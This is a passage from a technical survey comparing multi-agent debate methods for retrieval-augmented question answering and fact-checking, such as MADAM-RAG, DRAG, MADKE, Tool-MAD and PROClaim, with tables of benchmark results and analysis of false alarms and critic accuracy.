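| | MADAM-RAG | 43.1% | 58.2% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | No documents | 26.4% | 1.8% | 4.2% |
| | All documents in one prompt | 38.5% | 41.2% | 20.6% |
| | Astute RAG | 44.6% | 39.8% | 20.8% |
| | MADAM-RAG | 57.7% | 52.7% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No documents | 31.0% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| | All documents in one prompt | 21.0% | 51.5% | 25.0% |
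| | Astute RAG | 34.0% | 15.0% | 13.0% |
| | MADAM-RAG | 38.5% | 63.0% | 28.0% |

MADAM-RAG had the highest score in every comparison. Its lead over the single prompt was largest on FaithEval, at 16 to 19 points, and smallest on RAMDocs, at 2 to 6 points. With Llama, the RAMDocs lead is nine questions out of 500, which could easily be due to chance. The GPT-4o-mini results seem to come from a smaller sample, since 2.5% of 500 isn't a whole number of questions. If the sample was 200, the three-point RAMDocs lead with that model is six questions.

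The FaithEval scores are low for a task with one right answer. If one document gives the right name and another gives a wrong one, picking one at random would be right half the time. GPT-4o-mini did worse with all the documents than with none. The scores are probably low because the prompts ask for "all possible correct answers", so a model that lists both names scores zero. MADAM-RAG may therefore do better on this test partly because it more often settles on one answer.

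### How much the debate adds

Wang and colleagues also ran Llama with and without the aggregator, and with one to three rounds. Without an aggregator, the system simply joined all the agents' answers together. These are the FaithEval results:

| | One round | Up to three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without aggregator | 3.0% | 24.1% |
| With aggregator | 37.8% | 43.1% |

(The figures without an aggregator come from the gains that the authors report. They print the 3.0% as 30.00, but their other numbers add up only if it is 3.0.)

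The 3.0% is an effect of the scoring, because the joined answers almost always include the false one. It is more informative to compare the single prompt, at 27.3%, with one round plus an aggregator, at 37.8%. In that round, the agents read separately and the aggregator combines their answers, but no agent responds to another. Separate reading and aggregation therefore account for 10.5 points of MADAM-RAG's 15.8-point gain over the single prompt, and the exchange between agents accounts for the other 5.3.

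The exchange made even less difference on RAMDocs. With the aggregator, precision (here, the share of the system's answers that are correct) rose from 67.4% after one round to 68.5% after two and 68.6% after three, while recall (the share of valid answers that the system includes) fell slightly. Wang and colleagues accept this trade because they consider repeating a falsehood worse than omitting a valid answer. Their preference is reasonable for many uses, but omitting valid answers is a form of over-flagging.

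Newer models make this mistake too when they filter documents in a single prompt. In *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026) gave models sets of 30 short passages from RAMDocs and asked them to keep the largest consistent group. They compared this with QXR, a method that repeatedly has the model check whether a smaller group is consistent until it finds the few passages that clash. QXR then removes just enough of them to end the conflict.

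| Model | One prompt: precision | One prompt: valid passages kept | QXR: precision | QXR: valid passages kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.9% | 57.5% | 92.5% | 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.2% | 81.4% | 88.7% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.5% | 82.2% | 86.0% | 95.2% |

Precision here is the share of kept passages that belong in the consistent group. In a single prompt, Haiku discarded more than 40% of the valid passages. QXR kept more of them, but it also kept more conflicting passages. For Sonnet, the loss in precision outweighed the gain in recall, and F1 fell from 88.2 to 87.0. He et al. also warn that a consistent set of passages isn't necessarily true.

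### When the only evidence is false

The agent with document 3 has read only that the basketball player was born in 1998. It can't look up another biography, so it can change its answer only by deferring to the aggregator or relying on what it learned in training. Unlike BLUEmed's judge, the aggregator receives no passages of its own, so it can't check whether an agent has quoted its document correctly.

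For a famous athlete, the model's memory is probably enough to tell which answer is right. Sometimes the explanations also contain a clue, such as the 1984 date. But if the documents are about an obscure person and differ only in one year, nothing in the debate shows which year is right. Having each agent read a different document then protects false minority answers as well as true ones.

To test the effect of adding falsehoods, Wang and colleagues used 200 questions, each with two valid answers and one document supporting each answer. They then added one, two or three documents supporting the same false answer. Accuracy fell by 46% for both the single prompt and Astute RAG. MADAM-RAG's accuracy also fell but stayed the highest at each level. With three false documents, the aggregator receives three responses for the false answer and one for each valid answer, so counting responses would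 favour the false answer.

One remedy is to judge the sources as well as their claims. For factual conflicts, *ConflictRAG* has a language model score each document for authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the others. It then gives more weight to the criteria on which the documents differ most. The developers acknowledge that the consistency score can favour a wrong majority. RAMDocs would be a poor test of the other criteria, because its false documents are real passages with one detail changed and may look as authoritative as the originals.

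DRAG, also a hybrid, gives its debaters unequal access to the evidence. Another remedy is to let an agent search again. Korn compared a searching agent with MADAM-RAG and a single prompt, using GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, for all three. The test had 921 factual questions, and the top ten passages from the first search for each question included at least one with the answer.

| System | Correct, no false passage added | Failed because of one false passage |
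|---|---|---|
| All documents in one prompt | 92.0% | 49.3% |
| MADAM-RAG | 56.6% | 44.7% |
| One agent that can search again | 92.4% | 14.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the system had answered correctly before and for which the search returned the false passage. The searching agent failed on about a third as many of these questions as MADAM-RAG, probably because it could look for other passages that confirmed or contradicted the first ones.

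### A debate that can't decide

MADAM-RAG's 56.6% is surprisingly low, since the same model answered 92% of the questions correctly from a single prompt. Most of the difference came from questions on which MADAM-RAG didn't settle on an answer. Without any added false passage, it offered several answers without choosing one on 29.6% of the questions and gave no definite answer on another 11.7%. Many of its ten agents may have held passages that didn't contain the answer, which would have left the aggregator to pick out a few useful responses from a long list of guesses and "unknowns".

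The 44.7% failure rate seems to include answers that present both the true and the false claim. In another of Korn's tests, with a more persuasive false passage, 51.9% of MADAM-RAG's answers counted as failures under the same measure. But only 14 of the 921 answers stated something wrong without hedging, and 52.2% presented both claims. Under FaithEval's original rule, which rewards a model for reporting a contradiction, many of these answers might have counted as correct.

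Reports of contradictions are useful only if the system makes them mainly when a contradiction exists. MADAM-RAG hedged on 29.6% of its answers before Korn added a plainly written false passage to the collection, and on 42.8% afterward. The search returned that passage for about 61.5% of the questions. If MADAM-RAG still hedged on 29.6% of the rest, it hedged on about 51% of the questions where an agent had the false passage. By this estimate, it reported about half of the planted conflicts that reached an agent and raised a false alarm on about 30% of the questions without one.

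These results may understate what MADAM-RAG can do. Korn reimplemented the system, used the version in which agents read one another's raw responses, and ran it on a model that the original study didn't test. Most of the questions had a single answer, so they didn't test MADAM-RAG's main strength, which is keeping several valid answers.

It is therefore unclear whether a single reasoning model now matches MADAM-RAG on the mixed conflicts it was designed for. Korn's comparison favours the single model on questions with one answer, but it doesn't use RAMDocs. A study by He and colleagues used RAMDocs with newer models, but it measured which passages the models kept, not whether they answered correctly. Neither study provides a score comparable to the 34.4% that Llama 3.3 70B reached with MADAM-RAG. The models in the 2025 comparison are now two years old, and a lead of nine questions is weak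 evidence on whether current models would benefit from separate agents.

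## Letting the debate direct the search

BLUEmed's experts and MADAM-RAG's agents keep the same documents for the whole debate. If an objection reveals a gap in the evidence, they can't look for what is missing. Other hybrids let the agents search again and use the objection to write the new query.

*Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a system checking a claim about how many runs the baseball player Mel Ott batted in. The first searches returned figures for single seasons, so the system answered that it didn't have enough information. A later query asked for his career total and returned the exact number, 1,860.

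A mistaken objection can lead a new search away from the question, and an agent that has to defend one side may look only for passages that support that side. A single agent can also search again without a debate, as the one in Korn's test did, so debate improves the search only if another agent's objections lead to better queries than a single agent would write.

### Two debates in one system

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Removal of Hallucination on Hallucination*, introduced DRAG, which holds one debate about the search and then another about the answer. The debate about the search works as follows:

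1. The pool of queries *Q* starts with only the question itself. For each query, the system fetches three paragraphs from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.
2. A proponent argues that these paragraphs are sufficient. A challenger argues that they aren't, and either rewords a query or adds a new one.
3. A judge reads the paragraphs and both arguments and names a winner. If the proponent wins, the search ends. If the challenger wins, the system updates the pool, searches again and starts another round, up to a maximum of three.

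When the challenger wins round *j*, the new pool contains the old queries worth keeping and the challenger's additions:

*Q*<sup>*j*+1</sup> = (*Q*<sup>*j*</sup> ∩ *Q*<sub>useful</sub>) ∪ *Q*<sub>new</sub>

In the second debate, a proponent answers from the paragraphs and a challenger answers from memory. Each then reads the other's answer and revises its own. After three rounds, a judge picks the final answer using the question and the two agents' responses, but not the paragraphs. Hu and colleagues withhold the paragraphs from the challenger because they expect agents that all read the same text to accept it too easily.

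In one example, the question is whom Fez marries in the television series *That '70s Show*. According to a retrieved passage, he marries Laurie Forman to avoid deportation. The proponent cited this passage but first answered Nina, a girlfriend of his, while the challenger answered Jackie Burkhart, another character. After reading the challenger's answer, the proponent returned to the passage and switched to Laurie Forman, and the challenger agreed.

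In another example, the agents debated where Elizabeth of Rhuddlan's father was born. The passages identify him as King Edward I of England. One agent cited them and correctly answered Westminster in all three rounds. The other named two different men as her father and finally answered Oxford Castle. The judge, which couldn't check the passages, chose Oxford Castle.

### Neither, debate, retrieval or both

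Hu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from each of six datasets. They ran the model alone, in a debate without documents, with a single search, and in DRAG. Most questions in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA ask for one fact. Questions in HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA (2Wiki below) often require combining facts, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. Scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match a reference answer.

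| Test set | Neither | Debate | Retrieval | Both (DRAG) | Sum of the separate gains | Gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 17.4 | 21.8 | 38.2 | 36.8 | 25.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA | 56.6 | 56.4 | 60.8 | 60.8 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| PopQA | 19.2 | 21.4 | 37.6 | 38.6 | 20.6 | 19.4 |
| 2Wiki | 8.6 | 18.2 | 14.8 | 28.8 | 15.8 | 20.2 |
| HotpotQA | 16.8 | 23.0 | 25.8 | 30.8 | 15.2 | 14.0 |
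| StrategyQA | 63.2 | 66.2 | 62.6 | 69.2 | 2.4 | 6.0 |

On 2Wiki, combining debate and retrieval gained 4.4 points more than the sum of their separate gains. On HotpotQA, the combination gained slightly less than the sum. On Natural Questions, DRAG scored 1.4 points below retrieval without debate.

With 500 questions, each score has a margin of error of up to about four points, so the surplus on 2Wiki and the loss on Natural Questions could both be due to chance. DRAG's 14-point lead over plain retrieval on 2Wiki is too large to be due to chance.

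The systems compared also differ in more than whether they use retrieval and debate. The debate without documents follows the procedure of Du and colleagues, in which no agent has a special role, while DRAG has a proponent, a challenger and a judge. Some of the other systems also had sample questions in their prompts, but DRAG didn't.

DRAG has a smaller advantage over a single agent that searches repeatedly. IRCoT, which alternates between a step of reasoning and a new search, scored 22.8 on 2Wiki, closing more than half the gap between plain retrieval and DRAG. Iter-RetGen, which uses its draft answer to search again, beat DRAG by one to four points on all three single-fact sets but scored only 15.0 on 2Wiki.

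Other work also suggests that debate helps more when a question takes several steps. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), debate improved results more on reasoning tasks than on tasks that mainly test factual recall. Lo, Shalin and Garrett (2026), in *Claim Verification with Adversarial Reasoning and Planning*, found that opposing agents and repeated retrieval both improved fact-checking, with larger benefits on more complex claims.

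### Which debate helped

Hu and colleagues also ran DRAG with only one of its two debates, and with both debaters given documents in the debate about the answer.

| System | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 38.2 | 60.8 | 37.6 | 14.8 | 25.8 | 62.6 |
| With the query debate only | 38.2 | 57.2 | 39.6 | 16.0 | 28.2 | 64.6 |
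| With the answer debate only | 34.4 | 60.4 | 37.6 | 26.0 | 30.2 | 68.8 |
| DRAG | 36.8 | 60.8 | 38.6 | 28.8 | 30.8 | 69.2 |
| DRAG with documents for both debaters | 35.2 | 57.4 | 37.8 | 22.0 | 30.0 | 68.2 |

The debate about the answer produced most of the gain. On 2Wiki, that debate alone added 11.2 points to plain retrieval, while the query debate added 1.2. The query debate added about two points on three other datasets and lowered the TriviaQA score by 3.6.

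One reason for the small effect is that the query debate rarely changed the search. The debate lasted an average of 1.57 rounds on 2Wiki and 1.27 on Natural Questions. Since each debate has at least one round, the judge must have accepted the original search for at least 43% of questions on 2Wiki and 73% on Natural Questions. DRAG finished with an average of 1.06 to 1.17 queries per question, although this count doesn't include queries that the challenger reworded.

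Giving both debaters the documents lowered the score on every set, by 6.8 points on 2Wiki and by 0.8 to 3.4 on the others. This complicates the case for combining retrieval and debate, because a debater without the documents was more useful here than a second debater with them.

A small test in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points the same way. On 98 questions that require combining facts, a three-agent debate with GPT-OSS-120B answered about 54% correctly without documents. Accuracy was 60.2% when one agent received a passage with relevant true information and 46.9% when all three did, though the sample is too small to establish either change. A single agent with such a passage scored 78.2% on a larger set of 381 questions, so the debating agents may have failed to use much of the evidence.

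### More rounds

This table shows how DRAG's average score over the six sets changed with the length of the answer debate. The averages come from the scores Hu and colleagues report for each set.

| Rounds of the answer debate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 40.6 | 45.2 | 44.1 | 44.2 | 43.6 |

The first round produced the whole gain. In that round, the judge chooses between two answers that the agents wrote without reading each other's arguments. The reported total of seven model calls for three rounds fits this reading, with two calls per round and one for the judge. Much of DRAG's benefit therefore seems to come from having one answer based on documents and another based on memory.

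Later rounds often reduced accuracy. On HotpotQA, the score fell from 33.4 after one round to 31.2 after two, and on TriviaQA it fell from 62.4 to 60.2, but on 2Wiki it rose slightly until the third round. Hu and colleagues attribute the declines to problem drift, in which a long discussion adds complications and moves away from the original question.

Some newer systems try to limit drift by debating less. In *Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026), agents compare their chains of reasoning and debate only the part that leads to their first disagreement. *CLAIR-Fin* (2026), a system for financial questions, sends only claims with weak evidence to debate, which were 64.6% of all claims.

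### When the search missed the answer

The debate about the answer helped most on questions where no retrieved paragraph contained the reference answer. Hu and colleagues report results for these questions on four question sets. Subtracting these results from the full results gives the number of right answers on the remaining questions, if both come from the same runs.

| Test set | Answer not retrieved: right without the answer debate | Right with it | Answer retrieved: right without the answer debate | Right with it |
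|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 5 of 139 | 7 | 186 of 361 | 177 |
| TriviaQA | 22 of 176 | 51 | 264 of 324 | 253 |
| 2Wiki | 24 of 338 | 65 | 56 of 162 | 79 |
| HotpotQA | 29 of 311 | 54 | 112 of 189 | 100 |

(The paper gives 331 HotpotQA questions without a retrieved answer, but its percentages fit 311.)

When the search failed, the challenger could sometimes supply an answer from memory that the proponent didn't have. But on three of the four sets, the debate also lost some right answers when the search had succeeded. On HotpotQA, it gained 25 right answers where the search had failed and lost 12 where it had succeeded. The losses are small enough that some could be chance, but they are consistent with an agent without documents sometimes persuading the other agent or the judge to reject good evidence.

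The size of the first group may also be misleading. 2Wiki and HotpotQA both include yes-or-no questions. If Hu and colleagues looked for the exact words of the reference answer, they would count many of these questions as missing an answer even when the paragraphs contained enough information to answer them.

### A shared pool of evidence

*Learning to Break* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduces MADKE, which searches only once but lets the debate affect which passages each agent reads. The system fetches five passages from Wikipedia and five short descriptions of web pages from Google. Before each turn, each agent chooses up to three items from this pool or reports that it contains nothing useful. From the second round on, an agent also considers its previous answer when choosing.

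The debate ends when a judge finds that the two agents agree, or after three rounds. Another model call then summarizes the final answer. An objection can lead an agent to a passage it had ignored, but it can't bring in a document that the first search missed.

The MADKE experiments are another two-by-two test. These are the results with Qwen1.5-72B, an open model from 2024, on 500 questions or claims per set. GPT-4 graded the answers on the first four sets. On FEVER, a set of claims based on Wikipedia, the system had to choose the correct label from three.

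| Test set | Neither | Debate | Retrieval | Both (MADKE) | Sum of the separate gains | Gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 55.0 | 66.0 | 71.0 | 74.8 | 27.0 | 19.8 |
| TriviaQA | 70.6 | 79.6 | 76.2 | 87.4 | 14.6 | 16.8 |
| 2Wiki | 26.0 | 34.4 | 30.4 | 35.0 | 12.8 | 9.0 |
| HotpotQA | 42.8 | 54.8 | 53.8 | 62.2 | 23.0 | 19.4 |
| FEVER | 59.6 | 51.6 | 66.8 | 68.6 | −0.8 | 9.0 |

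MADKE scored higher than retrieval or debate alone on every dataset. On 2Wiki, unlike in the DRAG experiment, the gain from combining them was smaller than the sum of their separate gains, and MADKE was only 0.6 points better than debate alone. On Natural Questions, adding debate to retrieval helped. DRAG's larger-than-sum gain therefore doesn't show that combining the two methods generally gives an extra benefit on questions with several steps.

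Part of the gain from debate comes from its prompt, which tells the agents to think step by step. With this instruction but no debate, Qwen scored 51.4 on HotpotQA and 64.8 on Natural Questions. Debate without documents scored only 3.4 and 1.2 points higher.

For fact-checking, retrieval alone was often enough. On FEVER, it scored 64.6 with GPT-3.5, while MADKE scored 61.2. With the smaller Qwen1.5-32B, retrieval alone scored 66.4 and MADKE scored 64.6.

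MADKE did better when the retrieved passages were poor. On medical exam questions, with passages from textbooks instead of Google, retrieval lowered Qwen1.5-72B's accuracy from 65.9% to 52.4%, while MADKE reached 70.9%. MADKE's agents could decline to use unhelpful passages, but the single agent received all of them. Wang and colleagues didn't test a single agent that could choose its passages, so the advantage may come from that choice rather than from debate.

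The experiments also show that agreement between agents can be weak evidence that their answer is correct. Without documents, two copies of Qwen1.5-72B ended up agreeing on 96.6% of the 2Wiki questions, but they agreed on a correct answer for only 27.2%. With documents, they agreed on 93.2% and were both correct on 34.2%.

### Two agents with different tools

In Tool-MAD, each agent has its own source and can write a new query in every round. One searches an index of Wikipedia articles, and the other searches the live web. A debate about a claim runs as follows:

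1. Each agent writes a query from the claim, receives three documents from its source, and answers that the claim is supported, refuted or impossible to decide from the evidence.
2. The system scores both answers for faithfulness and relevance. If the agents agree and all the scores are high enough, the debate ends.
3. Otherwise, each agent reads the other's answer, keeps or changes its query, searches again and writes a new answer.
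4. If the agents haven't settled the matter after three rounds, a judge decides. It reads the whole debate and each agent's average scores.

To calculate faithfulness, a language model splits an answer into single statements and checks each one against the documents the agent retrieved:

*F* = statements that the documents support / all statements in the answer

An answer with four supported statements out of five scores 0.8, which passes the threshold of 0.7. To score relevance, a language model writes questions that the answer could address, and the system measures how similar they are to the original question. The relevance threshold is 0.8.

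Faithfulness measures how well the retrieved text supports an answer, not whether the answer is true. The published algorithm also adds up each agent's scores over the rounds before comparing them with the thresholds. If the program does the same, two answers with a faithfulness of only 0.4 each would pass after the second round.

Jeong and colleagues compared Tool-MAD with other systems on four sets of claims. FEVER and FEVEROUS are based on Wikipedia. FAVIQ and AVeriTeC contain claims that arose in real use, and some of AVeriTeC's are political. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that match the label.

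| Model | System | FEVER | FEVEROUS | FAVIQ | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Alone | 62.0 | 37.0 | 56.0 | 33.0 |
| | One agent with the Wikipedia index | 62.0 | 24.0 | 66.0 | 24.0 |
| | Debate without documents | 71.0 | 36.5 | 68.0 | 36.0 |
| | MADKE | 72.0 | 66.0 | 75.5 | 58.5 |
| | Tool-MAD | 73.0 | 71.5 | 77.5 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Alone | 69.5 | 49.0 | 64.0 | 51.0 |
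| | One agent with the Wikipedia index | 73.5 | 51.0 | 65.5 | 35.5 |
| | Debate without documents | 54.0 | 31.5 | 58.5 | 39.5 |
| | MADKE | 62.5 | 61.0 | 71.5 | 31.0 |
| | Tool-MAD | 74.0 | 77.0 | 78.5 | 66.5 |

Tool-MAD had the highest score in every column for both models. But each set has only 200 claims, so the scores have a margin of error of about six points either way. With GPT-4o-mini, its lead over MADKE was between 1 and 5.5 points, or 2 to 11 claims, and any of these differences could be due to chance.

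The lead was larger with Llama, partly because the other debates did badly. Debate without documents scored below Llama alone on all four sets. MADKE scored 31.0 on AVeriTeC, against 51.0 for Llama alone, although it did well on the same set with GPT-4o-mini. Such a large reversal suggests that the procedure or its prompts didn't suit Llama. In Jeong and colleagues' debate without documents, the agents competed, so its results don't show how agents that try to agree would have done.

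The comparison doesn't show that Tool-MAD needs two agents, because no single agent was tested with both tools, only with the Wikipedia index. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, scored 71.0, 67.5, 77.0 and 49.0 on the four sets without any documents. On three of them, it came within four points of Tool-MAD with GPT-4o-mini.

An ablation of the tools gives a better idea of where the gain comes from. It keeps the debate the same and changes only what each agent can search:

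| First agent | Second agent | FEVER | FEVEROUS | FAVIQ | AVeriTeC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | No tool | 62.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 45.0 | 51.8 |
| Web | No tool | 60.5 | 43.0 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 55.1 |
| Wikipedia | No tool | 65.5 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 58.0 | 61.1 |
| Web | Web | 67.0 | 60.5 | 68.5 | 55.5 | 62.9 |
| Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 67.5 | 60.5 | 68.5 | 56.5 | 63.3 |
| Wikipedia | Web | 73.0 | 71.5 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 71.0 |

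Two agents with different sources scored about eight points higher on average than two with the same source, which supports the idea that debaters help most when each can find something the other can't. Giving the second agent the same tool as the first also raised the average score, whichever tool it was, so the results don't support DRAG's finding that one agent should have no documents.

The single-agent result also looks suspiciously low. On FEVEROUS, two agents with the Wikipedia index scored 60.5, while one agent with the same index scored 24.0, lower than the model scored with no documents. Debate might explain part of this gap, but the single agent also used a different prompt and procedure, which may have worked poorly.

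The most direct test of repeated search compares the full system with one that uses the original claim as its query in every round. Letting the agents rewrite their queries added 2 points on FEVER, 2.5 on FEVEROUS, 1 on AVeriTeC and nothing on FAVIQ, or at most five claims per set. The Mel Ott example shows that a better query can correct a verdict, but this seems to have happened rarely. Most of Tool-MAD's advantage must come from something else, such as its two different sources.

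*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) also found that repeated search by a single agent had little effect. The study used a model with nine billion parameters and compared several methods of asking follow-up questions with a single search on 293 claims. When the collections were small and the evidence was easy to find, the follow-up methods used two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain. With full collections, including about twenty million Wikipedia passages, the accuracy of a single search fell by 17 to 29 points, and none of the follow-up methods recovered the loss. The model was small, and a stronger one might write better queries.

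### False alarms in fact-checking debates

Accuracy on these tests doesn't by itself measure over-flagging. Suppose two systems each check 100 true claims and 100 false ones. One catches every false claim but also calls 50 true claims false. The other accepts every true claim but misses 50 false ones. Both have an accuracy of 75%, but their false-alarm rates are 50% and 0%.

A third possible verdict, "not enough information", makes accuracy even harder to interpret. A system that gives this verdict on a true claim gets the same score as one that calls the claim false, although only the second has raised a false alarm. Jeong and colleagues report that debates without enough evidence often ended in this verdict, but they don't break down their results by label, so it is unclear whether Tool-MAD's higher accuracy reflects fewer false alarms, fewer missed errors or fewer undecided claims.

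Newer evidence can also create apparent false alarms when the labels are old. In one Tool-MAD debate about the Fort Myers police department, a web search found that the police chief had recently died, which seemed to refute the claim. The claim was still marked as supported because its label predated the death.

A verdict can be undecided even when the search found all the evidence. In the test by Pavlíček and colleagues with small collections, a single search led to "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence settled. The judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them, so more searching couldn't have fixed those errors. The judge left 15 of the 33 undecided, and for the other 18 it gave a definite verdict that a program's validation rules then cancelled.

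A debate can make this caution worse. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, describes a debate-like hearing. In an earlier experiment, the hearing could search for evidence but gave three fewer correct verdicts than a single judge on each of two sets of 100 claims. All the losses were cases the hearing declined to decide or failed to finish.

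*Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate with Progressive RAG* (Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues, 2026) describes PROClaim, a more elaborate system that searches in every round. PROClaim checks claims about COVID-19 against summaries of medical papers. One agent defends the claim and another attacks it. In each round, both specify what further evidence to look for, a presiding judge refines their queries, and the system adds only passages that differ enough from those it already has. The agents then swap sides and debate again, and three judges based on different models vote. The paper also describes the direction of the judges' errors.

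On 120 claims, PROClaim's accuracy was 81.7%. Without the repeated search, it was 74.2% and the judges agreed with one another more often, another example of agreement rising as accuracy falls. But removing the search also cut the maximum debate length from ten rounds to three, so shorter debates may explain some of the drop. The 7.5-point difference could also be ordinary variation, since three runs of the full system scored 95.0%, 81.7% and 79.0%. A single call to GPT-5-mini with retrieval scored 85.8%, higher than two of those three runs.

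The swap of sides shows that a persuasive argument may be poor evidence of the truth. One false claim was that heart muscle damage is not associated with COVID-19 in hospital patients. GPT-5-mini first defended it by arguing that signs of heart damage also occur in other severe illnesses. After the swap, it cited autopsies as proof of the damage. Another model rated its consistency at 9 out of 10, and Chowdhury and colleagues take this as a sign that the arguments rest on evidence. But the result also fits Chen and colleagues' worst case, in which debaters are persuasive whether or not their side is right.

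All three judges rejected claims or called them inconclusive too often. DeepSeek-R1 tended to reject true claims, while Hermes 3 405B often called them inconclusive. PROClaim therefore counts a claim as supported unless the panel clearly rejects it. This avoids flagging true claims that the panel can't settle, but it also passes false claims when the evidence against them is weak.

The test doesn't show all the errors this rule can cause, because Chowdhury and colleagues left out claims that the evidence could neither support nor refute. In use, PROClaim would mark such a claim as supported whenever its judges correctly found the evidence inconclusive.

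## Critics that must show evidence

PROClaim searched for new evidence in every round, but its judges still rejected too many true claims. A judge could reject a claim without citing any of the retrieved passages. Some systems therefore ground the objection instead of the answer. An objection counts only if the critic supplies something that another agent or a program can check.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim together with a witness, such as a counterexample, a failing test or a contradiction within the answer. The critique is valid if a verifier with a limited budget upholds it after examining the witness. A specific counterexample is easier to test than a vague objection such as "this proof looks weak". A critic may also object that an answer leaves something unjustified, but must name the gap.

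### When a critic does more good than harm

In *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, Parmar, Mehta and colleagues at Meta (2026) worked out how accurate a critic has to be. They studied data cleaning, which means finding and correcting faults in tables, such as misspelled names, missing values and dates in mixed formats. In their debates, a generator agent proposes a result, a critic challenges it and the generator revises it, for up to three rounds.

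Consider a single item in the result, such as one corrected cell. There are four cases:

| | Critic judges the item correctly | Critic judges the item wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Item is right | It stays right | The generator spoils it |
| Item is wrong | The generator may repair it | It stays wrong |

Let *g* be the share of items that the generator gets right, *c* the share that the critic judges correctly, and *f* the chance that the generator repairs an error once the critic has caught it. (Parmar and colleagues write these as *p*<sub>*g*</sub>, *p*<sub>*c*</sub> and *p*<sub>*r*</sub>.) The debate rescues a share (1 − *g*)*cf* of the items and spoils a share *g*(1 − *c*), so it helps when

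(1 − *g*) × *c* × *f* > *g* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose the generator is right 80% of the time and repairs 90% of the errors that the critic catches. Out of 1,000 items, a critic that is right 75% of the time fixes 135 (1,000 × 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.9) and ruins 200 (1,000 × 0.8 × 0.25). A critic that is right 90% of the time fixes 162 and ruins 80. The critic breaks even when it is right about 82% of the time.

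The critic has to be even better when errors are hard to repair. Parmar and colleagues estimate *f* at about 0.2 for open-ended writing tasks, where the generator may replace one mistake with another. With the same generator, the critic would have to be right more than 95% of the time.

The generator may also ignore some objections. If it ignores good and bad ones equally often, both sides of the inequality shrink by the same proportion, so the debate has a smaller effect in the same direction. An evidence requirement can change the direction only if it makes the generator more likely to accept a good objection than a bad one.

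The condition has a weakness, because it uses the same number *c* for catching errors and for leaving correct items alone. A version with recall *h* and false-alarm rate *a* separates them:

(1 − *g*) × *h* × *f* > *g* × *a*

With the same generator, a critic that catches 95% of the errors and flags 30% of the correct items fixes 171 items out of 1,000 and ruins 240. A critic that catches 60% of the errors and flags 5% of the correct items fixes 108 and ruins 40. The second critic is more useful here, even though it misses more errors, because most items are correct to begin with.

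*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that these two abilities depend on different things. In the study, 15 models judged one another's solutions to maths, knowledge and reasoning problems. The judges rejected correct solutions more often when the problems were harder. They often solved the problem themselves for comparison, and in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, the judge had made a mistake in its own solution.

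The share of errors the judges caught depended more on which model had made them. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong maths solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3 32B, whose mistakes were more consistent with the rest of the solution. So a better generator leaves fewer errors for a critic to catch, and those errors are harder to find.

### Better at finding errors, worse at writing repairs

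Parmar and colleagues tested the debate on two main tasks. In the detection task, the system listed the faulty cells in 100 tables of public data that other researchers had added errors to. In the writing task, it produced a sequence of cleaning operations for a table and a stated purpose, such as putting all phone numbers into one format. Gemini did 20 of the writing tasks, and the other models did 50 each.

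The score for the writing task is the share of operations that refer to a column that exists in the table. This score, called factual consistency in the paper, doesn't measure whether an operation is correct.

| Model | Detection (F1): alone | Detection (F1): with critic | Writing: alone | Writing: with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.191 | 0.465 | 0.871 | 0.855 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.078 | 0.388 | 0.796 | 0.667 |
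| Qwen3 235B | 0.150 | 0.226 | 0.912 | 0.785 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.145 | 0.219 | 0.800 | 0.645 |

The critic improved detection for every model. Claude's precision rose from 0.279 to 0.685 and its recall from 0.172 to 0.441, so a smaller share of its flags were false and it missed fewer errors. Parmar and colleagues attribute the gain to the critic removing false flags. But removing flags can't raise recall, so the debate must also have found errors that the generator had missed.

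Gemini's gain came mostly from formatting. Working alone, it scored zero on 87 of the 100 tables because a program couldn't read its output. With stricter formatting instructions, Gemini alone scored 0.374, only 0.014 below the debate. The size of Claude's gain is also uncertain. The critic added 27.4 points in the main test but 18.5 in another run on a different selection of tables, where Claude alone scored 0.301.

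On the writing task, all four models scored lower with a critic, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For Claude, the researchers also ran the operations and measured the share of cells that ended up correct, which was almost the same with a critic (89.9%) as without one (89.4%).

Parmar and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when it can check each item separately against the table. Dividing tasks into detection and writing is too simple, because the critic also helped with a kind of writing: when Claude had to list faulty cells together with their corrections, the critic raised its F1 from 0.206 to 0.467. When Claude had to give a single overall description of a table, the critic lowered its accuracy from 92% to 77%.

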